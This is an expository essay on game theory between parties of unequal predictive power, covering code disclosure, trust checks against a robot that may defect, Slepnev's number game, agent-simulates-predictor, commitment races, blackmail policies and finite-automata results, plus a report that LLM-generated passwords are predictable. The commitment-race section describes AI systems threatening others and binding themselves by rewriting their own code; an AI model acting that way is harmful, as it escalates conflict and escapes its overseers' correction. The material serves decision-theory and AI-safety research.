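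Alice already knows the robot's exact odds, so more information would not solve the problem. She needs a credible way to turn down a robot that is only slightly worth trusting. If she could commit to checking every robot and trusting only those that cooperate at least 95 per cent of the time, Bob would send one that cooperates exactly 95 per cent of the time. She would average 12,000 dollars after paying for the check, and he would average 24,000. But this works only if Bob can see that her rule is binding, so she would have to disclose something too. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* uses a stricter rule in its model of repeated tests, where the tester deploys an agent only if it behaved as intended. Under that rule, a robot that cooperates 83.3 per cent of the time would pass all ten of ten tests only about one time in six.

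Alice can also do without a binding rule if she has a safer way to deal with Bob. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues add an option to trust him partially, for example by secretly registering the business in a place with higher taxes and more secure banks. The robot cannot tell whether she has done so. In thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff first, the game is:

| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
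|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts fully | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Alice trusts partially | 10, 10 | −25, 25 |
| Alice walks away | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Bob can no longer lower the robot's cooperation rate to 83.3 per cent. If the robot cooperates less than 75/85 (88.2 per cent) of the time, Alice does better with partial trust than with full trust, and Bob's average falls from about 29,000 dollars to about 12,000. So he stops at 88.2 per cent, which leaves Alice a profit.

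In equilibrium, Bob sends this robot 92 per cent of the time and otherwise sends one that always defects. Alice checks 31 per cent of the time and trusts partially the rest of the time. She averages about 3,400 dollars and Bob about 17,200. The share of robots that always defect is proportional to the cost of the check. If a check cost more than about 4,800 dollars, Alice's profit would disappear.

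Checks also help when Alice and Bob have to agree on one of several ventures before either can trust the other. In the example from Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, Alice slightly prefers one of two ventures and Bob prefers the other. If they pick different ventures, they get nothing, so without checks both opt out and get 1 each. With checks, there is an equilibrium in which Bob usually picks Alice's favourite and occasionally his own, and she checks about 99 per cent of the time to find out which. The rate printed in the paper is about half, but at that rate Bob's favourite would bring him only about 11, and he would never pick it. Each check lowers her payoff by 1, and she averages about 9 and Bob about 22. But this arrangement is fragile. If Bob picked his favourite too often, Alice would start checking every time. He would then always pick it, she would have no reason to check, and cooperation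 would collapse.

### Where the randomness comes from

All of this protects Bob only if the other party cannot predict the draw. A program that generates random numbers from a fixed starting value, called a seed, gives the same numbers on every run, so a reader who has the seed can reproduce them. Bob therefore has to draw his random numbers from a source outside the code he discloses, such as a physical device or his operating system's random number generator.

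An AI agent that makes up a password itself doesn't meet this condition. *Vibe Password Generation*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the strongest GPT, Claude and Gemini models available at the time all generated weak passwords. According to VPN Central's *LLM-Generated Passwords Show Predictability, Repetition, and Low Entropy Flaws*, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same password in 18 of 50 runs, although that password looked strong, with 16 characters that included capitals, digits and symbols. The model's passwords had about 27 bits of entropy, compared with 98 bits from a secure generator. Entropy measures unpredictability, and each extra bit doubles the number of equally likely possibilities.

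The most common password came up 36 per cent of the time, so even the figure of 27 bits overstates how safe these passwords are against a partner with a single guess. Alice could exploit this without Bob's code if she knew which model he used and asked it for a password many times. In the start-up game, she would still leave the account alone, because with a 36 per cent chance of being right she would lose about 570 on average by guessing. The threat of prison protects Bob's money. An attacker who could guess repeatedly without being punished would probably get in.

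Irregular says that neither changing the prompt nor raising the temperature, the setting that controls how varied a model's output is, will fix this. Gizmodo reports the company's explanation that developers train language models to produce plausible text, which is predictable. A reader of Schneier's *LLMs Generate Predictable Passwords* (2026), a blog post on the finding, suggested that a good model could learn to ask the operating system for random numbers instead. That would give Bob the hidden draw he needs.

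### When to refuse

Bob should refuse to let Alice read his code if her best use of what she learns would hurt him more than the deal would help him. This is always true in a zero-sum game, because there is no joint gain from which she could compensate him. If he refuses, Alice, the stronger party, loses whatever she would have won, which is 1.8 minus the simulation cost in the guessing game with ten numbers.

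In the joint project, Bob's refusal to reveal his password also benefits Alice. If she insists on reading everything, she gets little or nothing, and if she accepts the limit, she gets 100. So it is in her interest to help Bob hide the password, for instance by buying him a device that generates it. A promise not to look would be worth much less to him, because she would gain up to 100 by breaking it and he cannot read her code to check whether she will keep it.

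Refusing to show anything is a mistake when Alice also has a reason to distrust Bob. In the game where he chooses between the joint project and the guessing game, she walks out if she can't tell which he will choose. Bob does best to let her check that choice with little loss to her payoff, while keeping the password and the number to himself. If each check took 3 off her payoff, Bob would pick the guessing game 2 per cent of the time and Alice would check one time in three. She would average 95 and he would average 100, compared with the 71 he gets when he opens all his code and each simulation takes 101 off her payoff.

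For partial disclosure to work, Alice has to be able to confirm that the code she sees determines Bob's choice and that nothing in the hidden part can override it. Bob also has to judge what a much better reader could work out from the part he shows, which is hard for the weaker party. For example, a developer may well think a 16-character password full of symbols is safe, even though anyone with access to the model that generated it could guess it.

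## Dividing a sum with a party that can predict you

Bob had to hide his password because Alice could profit from knowing it. But when two parties have to agree on how to share something, the weaker one may want the stronger one to predict what it will do. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) retells a game by Vladimir Slepnev in which a human takes almost everything from an AI agent that can predict the human perfectly.

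### Slepnev's game

The human and the agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote, in dollars. Otherwise, neither receives anything. For example, if the human writes 4 and the agent writes 3, they receive $4 and $3.

The agent can simulate the human in full. The human can't simulate the agent and knows only that it is a very powerful predictor. The human reasons that if they write 9, the agent will foresee this and write 1. So the human writes 9, which leaves the agent with these choices:

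| Agent writes | Agent gets | Human gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 or more | 0 | 0 |

The agent writes 1. Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that better prediction can harm an agent, and they compare the human's position to a "first mover advantage". The human has this advantage even without literally moving first, as long as they choose their number without regard to the agent's and the agent takes the human's number into account when choosing its own.

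The human should not write 10, because the agent would then receive nothing whatever it wrote and would have no reason to prefer 0 to any other number. If it picked at random, the human would average about 91 cents. If the players could write amounts in cents, the human could ask for $9.99 and leave the agent one cent.

The agent in this example follows updateless decision theory, under which an agent chooses the policy with the best results rather than the best action in its current situation. In the version that Soares and Fallenstein analyse, the agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and looks for a proof that one of its choices leads to that outcome. It finds no proof that any choice brings it $2 or more, because the human writes 9. It then proves that writing 1 brings it $1, so it writes 1. The agent reasons correctly, but the human had predicted that it would write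 1.

Without prediction, any two numbers that add up to 10 are an equilibrium, because neither player can ask for more without losing everything. There are eleven such pairs, and an even split is the obvious one to expect. The 9–1 split is already one of them. Prediction removes the others, because a human who knows that the agent will always look and always give its best reply has no reason to settle for 5.

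### When reading costs the reader

The small commitment game of Kovařík and colleagues works in the same way. Without reading, the reader gets 2 and the other player gets 1. Reading adds a third option for the reader, shown here at no cost, with the reader's payoff first:

| | Other player picks left | Other player picks right |
|---|---|---|
| Reader picks up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Reader picks down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
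| Reader reads, then replies | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |

The reader gets as much by reading as by picking down if the other player picks left, and more if the other player picks right. So reading is better if there is any chance that the other player will pick right, even by mistake. An equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if it survives small chances of error, and Kovařík and colleagues note that the old equilibrium loses this property when simulation is free. But once the reader always reads, the other player does better to pick right, and the reader gets 1.

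Charging the reader does not solve the problem. If the charge lowers its payoff by 0.2 each time it reads, there is an equilibrium in which the reader reads half the time and otherwise plays Up, while the other player plays Left 10 per cent of the time. The reader averages 0.9 and the other player averages 2. The old equilibrium still exists, so the reader does best if both sides expect it not to read at all.

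Whether the predictor loses depends on what would have happened without prediction. Suppose two agents want to meet but prefer different places. Each gets 2 if they meet at its own favourite, 1 if they meet at the other's, and 0 if they miss each other. If neither can predict the other, they may end up in an equilibrium where each goes to its own favourite two times in three and averages 0.67. If one agent always predicts, the other goes to its own favourite and the predictor follows. The predictor then gets 1, which is less than the 2 it would get at its own favourite but more than the 0.67 it would average in that equilibrium.

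Kovařík and colleagues group this game with Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Chicken is worse for the predictor. In one version, a driver gets 3 for going straight while the other swerves, 2 if both swerve, 1 for swerving alone and 0 in a crash. Without prediction, the drivers may each go straight half the time and average 1.5. A driver who always predicts the other ends up swerving alone and gets 1, its lowest payoff in any equilibrium of the game without prediction.

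### Agent simulates predictor

The same difficulty arises in a variant of Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. One box contains $1,000, and a second contains either $1 million or nothing. An agent can take both boxes or only the second. Before the agent chooses, a predictor studies it and puts the million in the second box only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind. If the predictor is reliable, agents that take only the second box get $1 million and agents that take both get $1,000. But the contents are already settled when the agent chooses, so taking both always gets the agent $1,000 more than taking only the second. Philosophers still disagree about the right choice.

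In the usual version, the predictor is far more capable than the agent. In 2010, Gary Drescher proposed the reverse, now known as "agent simulates predictor". The agent has much more computing power and can run the predictor's code, while the predictor is too weak to run the agent's. But the predictor can still reason that the agent will simulate it, find out what is in the second box, and then take both boxes whatever the answer is. It therefore leaves the second box empty, and the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000. A weaker agent that took only the second box would have got $1 million, because the predictor could have foreseen that choice.

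The online forum LessWrong hosted much of this discussion, and its index page *Agent Simulates Predictor* lists eight posts about the problem. Vladimir Nesov's proposed solution is for the agent to decide quickly, using only a small part of its computing power, so that the predictor can follow its reasoning. An agent that decides this way to take one box will find the million there. The difficulty is writing a general rule for when an agent should stop thinking. The proof-searching agent in Slepnev's game has no such rule and uses all its computing power.

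Another proposal is policy selection, in which the agent decides, before it learns anything, how it will respond to each thing it might learn. It might decide to take one box whatever its simulation of the predictor reveals. Simulating the predictor then does no harm, because the result does not change what the agent does. Oddly, an agent that somehow found the second box empty would have to take it anyway and get nothing, but the predictor fills the box because the agent is willing to do this. How early to choose a policy is an open question, because an agent that chooses late already knows too much, and one that chooses early may pick a bad policy out of ignorance.

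The outcome also depends on what the agent can prove about the predictor. Suppose both sides search for proofs, and the agent can search only up to a certain length but has stronger axioms, which let it prove that the predictor's logic is sound. The agent can then prove that the predictor fills the box if and only if the agent takes one box, so it takes one box and gets the million. Now suppose the agent has unlimited search and weaker axioms, while the predictor has limited search and stronger ones. The agent computes what the predictor did and takes both boxes, and the predictor can prove that it will. The agent's extra computing power doesn't help unless it can also prove that the predictor's logic is sound.

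The predictor expects the agent to take both boxes because of a correct argument about how this agent decides. If the agent decided differently, the same predictor would reach a different conclusion. So the problem is not unfair in the way some critics claim. They think its terms simply stipulate a predictor that always expects the agent to take both boxes, which no agent can do well against. The human in Slepnev's game likewise writes 9 only because of what they believe about the agent.

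### Commitment races

If an agent does better by settling on its demand early than by waiting to learn about the other agent, both agents have a reason to settle early. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, calls this a commitment race. He describes agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their actions and do not care how their situation came about. He calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone who is likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats themselves. In a game of Chicken between two of them, the first to throw out its steering wheel wins, because the other will then swerve.

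Which agent commits "first" here depends on what each knew about the other when it chose, not on clock time. An agent that commits on Tuesday without knowing the other's choice can beat one that committed on Monday, if the Monday agent had already predicted the Tuesday commitment and adapted to it. A stronger predictor can therefore lose such a race even if it computes much faster, because it learns about the other's commitments sooner.

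Both sides lose if they commit in ignorance of each other. In Slepnev's game, suppose each of two agents can either fix its demand at 9 before it learns anything, or wait, look and reply. If both wait, they split the money evenly. Let *p* be the probability that the other agent commits. Committing brings an average of 9 × (1 − *p*) dollars, and waiting brings 1 × *p* + 5 × (1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is 0.8, so in the equilibrium where both randomise, each commits 80 per cent of the time. They both commit, and both get nothing, 64 per cent of the time. The same calculation for smaller demands gives:

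| Fixed demand | Each agent commits | Both get nothing | Each averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 80% | 64% | $1.80 |
| 8 | 60% | 36% | $3.20 |
| 7 | 40% | 16% | $4.20 |
| 6 | 20% | 4% | $4.80 |

Both agents would be much better off if neither could commit to more than a modest demand. But if one agent expects the other to commit to demanding $6 one time in five and otherwise wait, it does better to commit to $9 than to $6, averaging $7.20 instead of $4.80.

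Kokotajlo's example does not depend on greed. Two AI systems each commit to punish anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying differently. One thinks it unfair to ask for more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain.

The gap between the two standards can be large. Suppose two systems share 10 units of something, and one of them can't use more than 6. The Nash solution gives each of them 5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives 6.25 to the system that can use everything and 3.75 to the other. If each commits to the standard that favours it years before they meet, their demands will add up to 11.25, and each will regard the other's demand as bullying.

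One objection is that clever agents would foresee this and commit to something better. Kokotajlo replies that the race pushes them to commit before they have thought enough, so they may not be very clever when they do. He compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either passing a growing pot of money to each other or ending the game by taking the larger share. Both gain if the game goes on, but each wants to end it just before the other does. Likewise, both agents gain from learning more before they commit, but each gains from committing slightly before the other.

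Another objection is that people rarely carry out ruinous threats. Kokotajlo answers that people are bad at binding themselves. As a toddler, a friend of his threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but she could not have gone through with it. An AI system might bind itself by changing its own code. It might also be harder to retaliate against and care less about its reputation. Kokotajlo calls his claims weakly held and ends by saying that he is not sure the problem is a big one.

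### Refusing to look

The stronger party's simplest defence is not to predict the weaker one. If the agent in Slepnev's game writes 5 without predicting the human, a human who knows this can do no better than write 5 too. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; ASI means artificial superintelligence) similarly argued that an agent can easily resist the other party's influence if it commits itself before simulating that party. The author soon became less sure, because the argument assumed that both parties could think clearly about what to commit to. Four days after posting the paper, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw and made only the weaker claim that the proposed solution stops a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into disaster.

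Not looking has two problems. First, to choose a sensible commitment, an agent has to think about what others are likely to commit to, and thinking carefully about a simple party is almost the same as simulating it. Second, the human has to believe that the agent isn't looking. Otherwise the human will write 9, the agent will write 5, and both will get nothing. The human can't verify this without reading the agent's code, which the human does badly.

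### Refusing unfair offers

The agent can also look at the other party's move but refuse to give its best reply. Kovařík and colleagues assume that the simulator always gives its best reply to what it sees, and they acknowledge that this limits how widely their results apply. In Slepnev's game, an agent could accept any demand up to 5 and write 10 against anything higher. A human who knew about this policy would write 5.

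Soares and Fallenstein defend policies of this kind with an example about blackmail. A researcher has the source code of an AI agent that trades shares, and can predict the agent perfectly. The researcher has also written a computer virus that will cost both of them at least $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million within a day. The researcher will release the virus only if sure that the agent will pay. An agent that decides after the release will pay, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. If the agent's policy is to refuse, the researcher foresees that and never releases the virus, so the agent loses nothing.

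The version of the code the researcher has also matters. In a variant of the example, the researcher holds a copy of the agent's original code, and the agent can rewrite itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. An agent that considers only what its actions cause won't rewrite itself, because nothing it does now can change the old copy. The researcher can work this out from the original code and releases the virus. An agent does better if it recognises that the old copy would reason as it does, so that its decision to refuse blackmail is also the copy's decision. Soares and Fallenstein say that nobody has yet formalised this kind of reasoning in a fully satisfactory way.

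Refusing unfair demands costs the agent little if the human ignores its policy. Suppose some humans adjust to the policy and write 5, while the rest write 9 regardless. An agent that accepts everything gets $1 from each human, because they all write 9. An agent that refuses unfair demands gets $5 from each human who adjusts and nothing from the others, so it earns more on average if more than one human in five adjusts.

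The agent can lose less to stubborn humans by refusing only some of the time. If it accepts a demand with a probability of 5 divided by that demand, asking for more than 5 brings the human no advantage:

| Human asks for | Agent accepts | Human averages | Agent averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | always | $5 | $5.00 |
| 6 | 83% | $5 | $3.33 |
| 7 | 71% | $5 | $2.14 |
| 8 | 62.5% | $5 | $1.25 |
| 9 | 56% | $5 | $0.56 |

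If the agent makes each of these probabilities slightly lower, the human does best to ask for 5. This rule also means that fewer deals fail when two systems honestly disagree about what is fair. The system that thinks 5 is fair would accept the other's demand for 6.25 about 80 per cent of the time.

But a policy of refusing is itself a commitment, and a human who has settled on 9 for good won't respond to it. Refusing therefore lets the stronger party take part in the race without having to be ignorant, but it doesn't end the race. The stronger party may even have a head start if its developers set the policy before it met anyone, though they would then have to decide what is fair without knowing whom it would meet.

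Some researchers try to reduce the losses when demands clash. In April 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, published an agenda for work on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to a game that leave every party at least as well off however the original game would have gone. Suppose two agents agree to toss a coin whenever their demands clash, and the winner's demand stands. Both will then ask for 9 every time, and each will get an average of $5, much more than $1.80. However, the agents still have to agree on the odds of the coin, and a badly chosen change can make things worse. For example, if a clash paid each agent $1, asking for 9 would never pay less than waiting, and two agents that both asked for 9 would get only $1 each.

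### Retaliation

The stronger party might also accept a bad deal now and punish the human later, or refuse the deal to discourage others. Its incentive depends on who will hear about it. Refusing a demand for $9 costs the agent $1. If one later human hears about the refusal and asks for $5 instead of $9, the agent gains $4. Kokotajlo accepts that concern for reputation matters most in most ordinary situations, as when a child refuses to give up lunch money because giving in would invite more bullying.

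He argues that this can fail when the stakes are high, and also when the parties meet repeatedly, because repeated games have many equilibria, some of them very unequal. An agent that deals only once with an anonymous human gains nothing from punishing them afterwards, and the human can work that out.

### What the weaker party needs

The human's advantage comes from being inflexible, and weakness helps only because it makes inflexibility believable. Suppose the human instead sends a program that reads the agent's code and gives the best reply to it. The agent can foresee this and send a program that always writes 9, so the human's program will write 1. The agent then gets $9, compared with the $1 it gets from a human who ignores its code. In this game, the weaker party should therefore show its own code but decline to read the other's, or at least make sure its decision doesn't depend on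 what it reads.

The commitment must also be one that the weaker party will keep. In Slepnev's game this is easy, because once the agent has written 1, the human does best to stay at 9. It is much harder in the commitment game. Once the reader has chosen up, the other player would do better to switch to left, which would give it 3 instead of 2 and leave the reader with nothing. A reader who suspects such a switch will choose down, so to be believed, the other player needs some way to lock its code, such as handing it to a third party that runs exactly what the reader saw.

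A very simple program gains nothing from even a firm commitment unless it can also withhold something the stronger party wants. Under Slepnev's rules, the agent gets nothing unless the human cooperates. If the agent could instead earn $4 by walking away, the human could ask for at most $5, which leaves the agent $5. If it could earn $8 elsewhere, the human could ask for only $1.

Even where there is a veto, a stronger party may be suspicious of a simple party that commits to a demand. In Slepnev's game, a rock with the number 9 written on it would do as well as the human if somebody collected its winnings. Refusing would not change the number on the rock. But an agent that always gives in to rocks invites people to send them, so it has reason to ask who placed the rock and why. The agents Kokotajlo describes don't ask this, because they ignore how their situation came about. Against an agent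 that does ask, a human does better with a demand that the agent would have accepted from an equal.

If the human doesn't know which kind of agent they face, the best demand depends on how likely each kind is. Suppose the agent either accepts any demand that leaves it at least $1 or refuses every demand above $5. Asking for $5 always succeeds, so asking for $9 brings the human more on average only if the chance of refusal is below 4/9, or about 44 per cent.

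## Repeated play between programs of unequal size

The human in Slepnev's game meets the agent only once, and the agent predicts perfectly. Parties that meet many times can also learn about each other by watching, and how much they learn depends on how much they can remember. Game theorists model such parties as finite automata and measure their memory by the number of internal states. They can then calculate how much more memory the stronger party needs before it gains anything, and how much less it needs once it has seen the weaker party's code.

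### Odds and evens

An automaton has a starting state, a rule that assigns an action to each state, and a rule that picks the next state from the current one and the other player's last action. Each player chooses an automaton, the two automata play the same game forever, and each player receives its average payoff per round. Two automata with *n* and *m* states have only *n* × *m* combinations of states, so their play eventually settles into a loop. The average depends only on payoffs in the loop, so losses in earlier rounds don't affect it.

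In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. Suppose the stronger party wins when the coins match. The weaker party's security level is then −1, the payoff for losing, since the stronger party might match whichever coin the weaker party chooses.

Suppose the weaker party's automaton cycles through three states, playing heads, heads, tails, whatever the other player does. A three-state automaton that plays the same sequence wins every round against it. A two-state automaton can't, because it would have only one state for heads and so would make the same next move after the first heads as after the second. It wins at most two rounds in three, which a one-state automaton that always plays heads also achieves.

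Automata in this model cannot randomize while they play, but a player can choose its automaton at random beforehand. One interpretation is that the player can think without limit but must have a simple device play for it.

### How large the gap must be

Ben-Porath (1993), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, proved that a larger automaton has no lasting advantage in repeated zero-sum games unless it is very much larger. If the weaker player has *n* states and the stronger player's size is a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*¹⁰, the average payoff approaches that of a single round in which both randomise optimally as *n* grows. In odds and evens, this payoff is 0. If the stronger player's size instead grows exponentially in *n*, and fast enough, it can hold the weaker player to the most that player could guarantee in a single round without randomising, which is −1 in odds and evens.

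The weaker party's defence, which Ben-Porath (1991) described in the working-paper version, is to toss a coin *n* times beforehand and use an automaton that repeats the results for ever. Suppose the weaker party has 1,000 states and the stronger party has a million. Each time the sequence starts again, the stronger party's automaton is in one of its million states. From any given state, its next 1,000 guesses are no better than guesses at fresh coin tosses, so the chance that it wins at least 60 per cent of them is at most about 2 in a billion. The chance that any of the million states does this well is therefore at most about 0.2 per cent, so the stronger party will almost certainly win fewer than 60 per cent of the rounds, however long they play. With 10,000 states against 100 million, the same calculation gives a limit of 53.5 per cent.

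The stronger party can win with an exponentially larger automaton that has a section for each *n*-state automaton the weaker party might be using. The larger automaton first plays the best reply to one candidate. If the weaker party makes a move that doesn't fit that candidate, it switches to the section for one that fits every move so far. Each section needs *n* states, so the total is *n* times the number of candidates. In odds and evens there are up to 2ⁿ × *n*²ⁿ candidates, which is 5,832 for three states and about 10⁵⁸ for twenty.

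Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* describes a much smaller automaton for the stronger party, which guesses at random instead of listing every candidate. It guesses the weaker party's next *n* moves and replies to each guess, and all *n* guesses are right with probability 1/2ⁿ. If they are, the weaker party's automaton, which has only *n* states, must have returned to a state it was in during those rounds. The stronger party's automaton guesses which round that was and repeats its own moves from there for ever. If any guess fails, it starts again with a new set of guesses. This takes a constant times *n*² × 2ⁿ states. For *n* = 20 and a constant of 5, that is about 2.1 billion states, and the chance of success is over 99 per cent.

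Makarov (2020), in *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*, proved that an automaton whose number of states is 2ⁿ times a polynomial in *n* can win all but finitely many rounds against every *n*-state automaton. He also proved that any automaton that does this needs about 2ⁿ states. Makarov notes that others had already proved the main results in more general form.

The weaker party could be repeating any of 2ⁿ sequences of *n* moves. Once the stronger party's automaton wins every round, its current state determines all its future moves, so it needs a different state for each sequence. For *n* = 20, that is 1,048,576 states.

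Neyman and Spencer (2008), in *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, found the corresponding threshold for all zero-sum games. The stronger party needs roughly *b*ⁿ states to predict a weaker party with *n* states whatever the payoffs are, where *b* is the smaller of the two players' numbers of actions. This is 2ⁿ in odds and evens and 3ⁿ in rock-paper-scissors, although fewer states may be enough in some games.

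The weaker party's protection does not vanish suddenly at the threshold. With 1.999ⁿ states, the stronger party already wins nearly every round. One of the proofs by Neyman and Spencer uses a limit on how well an automaton can predict a random sequence that the weaker party repeats. An automaton with *m* states can carry at most log₂ *m* bits of information about that sequence from one repetition to the next. In odds and evens, this gives the following limits as *n* grows:

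| Stronger party's states | Largest share of rounds it can win |
|---|---|
| a fixed power of *n* | 50% |
| 1.1ⁿ | 71% |
| 1.5ⁿ | 92% |
| 1.999ⁿ | 99.995% |
| 2ⁿ | 100% |

Nobody has shown how close the stronger party can come to the limits in the middle rows. Neyman conjectures that the stronger party's average payoff changes smoothly with its size, except perhaps at one point. Small automata have less protection than the first row suggests. If the weaker party has 20 states and the stronger party has 400, the same limit is 87 per cent.

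### Once the code is visible

If the stronger party knows which automaton it faces, it needs no more states than the *n* in the weaker party's automaton. Ben-Porath constructs an automaton that is a best reply and has one state for each of those *n* states. In each state, it plays the best reply to the weaker automaton's next move, then moves to the state that matches the weaker automaton's next state. It doesn't need to remember the history of play, because only the weaker automaton's current state matters. In odds and evens, the stronger party wins every round, including the first.

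For *n* = 20, disclosure therefore reduces what the stronger party needs from at least 1,048,576 states to 20. Partial disclosure falls in between, because a reader that has narrowed the possibilities to a list needs at most *n* states for each automaton on it:

| What the stronger party knows about a 20-state automaton | States it needs |
|---|---|
| The whole automaton | at most 20 |
| Everything except the starting state | at most 400 |
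| That it is one of 1,000 automata | at most 20,000 |
| Only that it has 20 states | at least 1,048,576 |

The secrecy of its choice protected the weaker party. Heads, heads, tails is no harder to beat than any other sequence of three moves, but an opponent that doesn't know the sequence must be prepared for all of them. Once the weaker party shows its automaton, an opponent with an automaton of the same size can win every round. As in any zero-sum game, the weaker party should refuse to show its code and be wary of revealing even parts of it.

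A program with much less memory than its opponent can't make full use of the opponent's code. Neyman proved that if *n* is much larger than *m* log *m*, there is a fixed sequence of *n* moves that a player can repeat openly and still average close to the value of the game against any *m*-state automaton. For example, if a player publishes a sequence of 28,000 random coin tosses, there is about a 99.8 per cent chance that no 20-state automaton can win more than 55 per cent of the rounds against it, even if the automaton's designer has studied the sequence.

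In games that are not zero-sum, an exponential gap in size matters less if the weaker party has a safe fixed action. Neyman and Spencer show that such a gap lowers the minimum that the weaker party must receive in equilibrium, from what it can guarantee by randomising to what it can guarantee with a fixed action. In the prisoner's dilemma both amounts are 1, which a player can guarantee by always defecting. The weaker party can therefore reveal its automaton without lowering its minimum, and it may want to do so to make demands.

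### Blackmail by the weaker party

*Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality* (Gilboa and Samet, 1989) studies repeated games between a player that must use a finite automaton and one with no limits on its strategy. In zero-sum games, the unlimited player has a strategy that drives the limited player's long-run average payoff down to that player's security level, whichever automaton it uses, so keeping the automaton secret does not protect it in the long run.

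For games in general, Gilboa and Samet proved that the unlimited player has a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the other player chooses, if the other player can use only connected automata, in which every state can be reached from every other. Fortnow and Whang, in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, explain that this condition excludes "vengeful" automata, which punish an early move forever. For example, one automaton might defect forever if the unlimited player opens with cooperation, and another might do so if it opens with defection, so no opening move is best against both. Against a connected automaton, the unlimited player can recover from any early mistake, so it can experiment until it understands the automaton and then play the best reply.

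Gilboa and Samet found that in some games the weaker party can use this dominant strategy to "blackmail" the stronger one, and they subtitled their paper *The Tyranny of the Weak*. The weaker party knows that the stronger one will learn its automaton and adapt, so it can choose the automaton whose best reply suits it most. In the prisoner's dilemma, four states are enough:

| State | It plays | Next state if the other cooperates | Next state if the other defects |
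|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperate | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | defect | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | defect | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | defect | 2 | 3 |

If the stronger party always cooperates, the automaton alternates between states 1 and 2. The stronger party then alternately gets 3 and 0, averaging 1.5, while the weaker party gets 3 and 5, averaging 4. These are the same unequal terms as in Tennenholtz's example, but here the weaker party sets them without the stronger party's agreement.

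The stronger party's best reply to this automaton is to cooperate in every round, including those where the automaton defects. If the stronger party defects in state 1, it gets 5, but it then has to cooperate three times for a payoff of 0 before the automaton cooperates again, so it averages 1.25. If it always defects, it averages 1.

With a larger automaton, the weaker party can get a higher average payoff. If the automaton cooperates in only two rounds out of five, the weaker party averages 4.2 and the stronger party averages 1.2, which is still more than the 1 it earns by always defecting. The weaker party's average cannot reach 4⅓, because the stronger party would then do no better than by always defecting.

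The stronger party's strategy is dominant only because the weaker party's automaton is already fixed. As in Slepnev's game, the stronger party might do better with a known policy of refusing unfair terms, although it would lose 0.5 per round by enforcing that policy against the four-state automaton.

### Disclosure saves time

The stronger party can quickly discover the terms of a four-state automaton by experiment, but larger automata can take a very long time to learn. Fortnow and Whang describe an automaton for the prisoner's dilemma that defects until the other player makes a particular sequence of moves, which acts as a password. After that, it cooperates as long as the other player defects.

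A 20-state automaton has a 19-move password, and for any search method, some password will go unfound for at least 524,288 rounds. Until then, the searcher averages at most 1 per round, compared with the 5 it could earn once it had the password. An agent that reads the code can enter the password in 19 rounds. A weaker party that wants to reward the stronger one for good behaviour should publish its automaton, because the stronger party may otherwise never learn what it has to do.

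Learning is much faster in matching pennies. Fortnow and Whang give a method that wins all but finitely many rounds against any finite automaton, and the number of rounds it needs to learn grows only polynomially with the automaton's size. The weaker player can't hide rewards or punishments here, because correctly predicting its next coin always wins 1. Each loss also shows the learner where its prediction was wrong.

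### A known last round

Extra memory can also harm both parties. If two players know they will play the prisoner's dilemma exactly 100 times, both will defect in the last round, since no rounds follow it. They then have no reason to cooperate in the 99th round, and the same reasoning carries back to the first. In every equilibrium without memory limits, they defect in every round.

Neyman proved that limits on memory can restore cooperation. If the game is long enough and each automaton's number of states lies between, say, the tenth root and the tenth power of the number of rounds, there is an equilibrium in which both players average close to the payoff from constant cooperation. But if both players have exponentially more states than there are rounds, the only equilibria are those of the game without memory limits, and both average 1. Two parties that expect a fixed number of dealings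 may therefore both gain by using simple programs, if each can check that the other's program is simple too.

### From automata to AI agents

An exponential gap in states is much smaller when measured in bits. A computer with *b* bits of memory can be in 2ᵇ different states, so 20 states need only 5 bits, and the 2.1 billion states in the guessing example need 31. The stronger party therefore needs about as many bits of memory as the weaker party has states, which is roughly enough to store the weaker party's repeating sequence and play it back.

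Ben-Porath's result means that having two or ten times as many bits of memory as the weaker party is not enough to gain an advantage, but an AI agent that keeps a record of past play can have far more than that. Any opponent that kept such a record would soon be able to predict an agent that repeated a secret sequence of 1,000 moves.

A best reply to an automaton with *n* states needs at most *n* states, so a reader can be sure of playing one only if it has enough memory for that many. A simple program that reads a large AI agent's code may lack the memory to keep track of the agent's state, however clear the code is. The agent might still be easy to beat if it behaves simply, because the program only needs to track the smallest automaton that behaves in the same way. *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* also leaves out the difficulty of choosing a good reply, which may be harder than keeping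 track of states for an AI agent that reads unfamiliar code.

Real programs can also draw fresh random numbers during play, as Bob's password generator does, and then need only one state to average 0 in odds and evens. Neyman calls the theory of zero-sum games trivial for automata that can randomise in this way. So only a party that can't get fresh random numbers needs the hidden sequence as a defence.

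Fortnow and Whang call finite automata a "very weak form of computation" and ask what happens if the weaker party can use any program that runs in a reasonable time. In matching pennies, the stronger party can still win eventually by working through a list of all such programs and moving to the next one whenever it loses. But in the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs from 0 to 4, Fortnow and Whang construct a program against which the best strategy averages 4 but no strategy that a computer can carry out averages more than 2.5.

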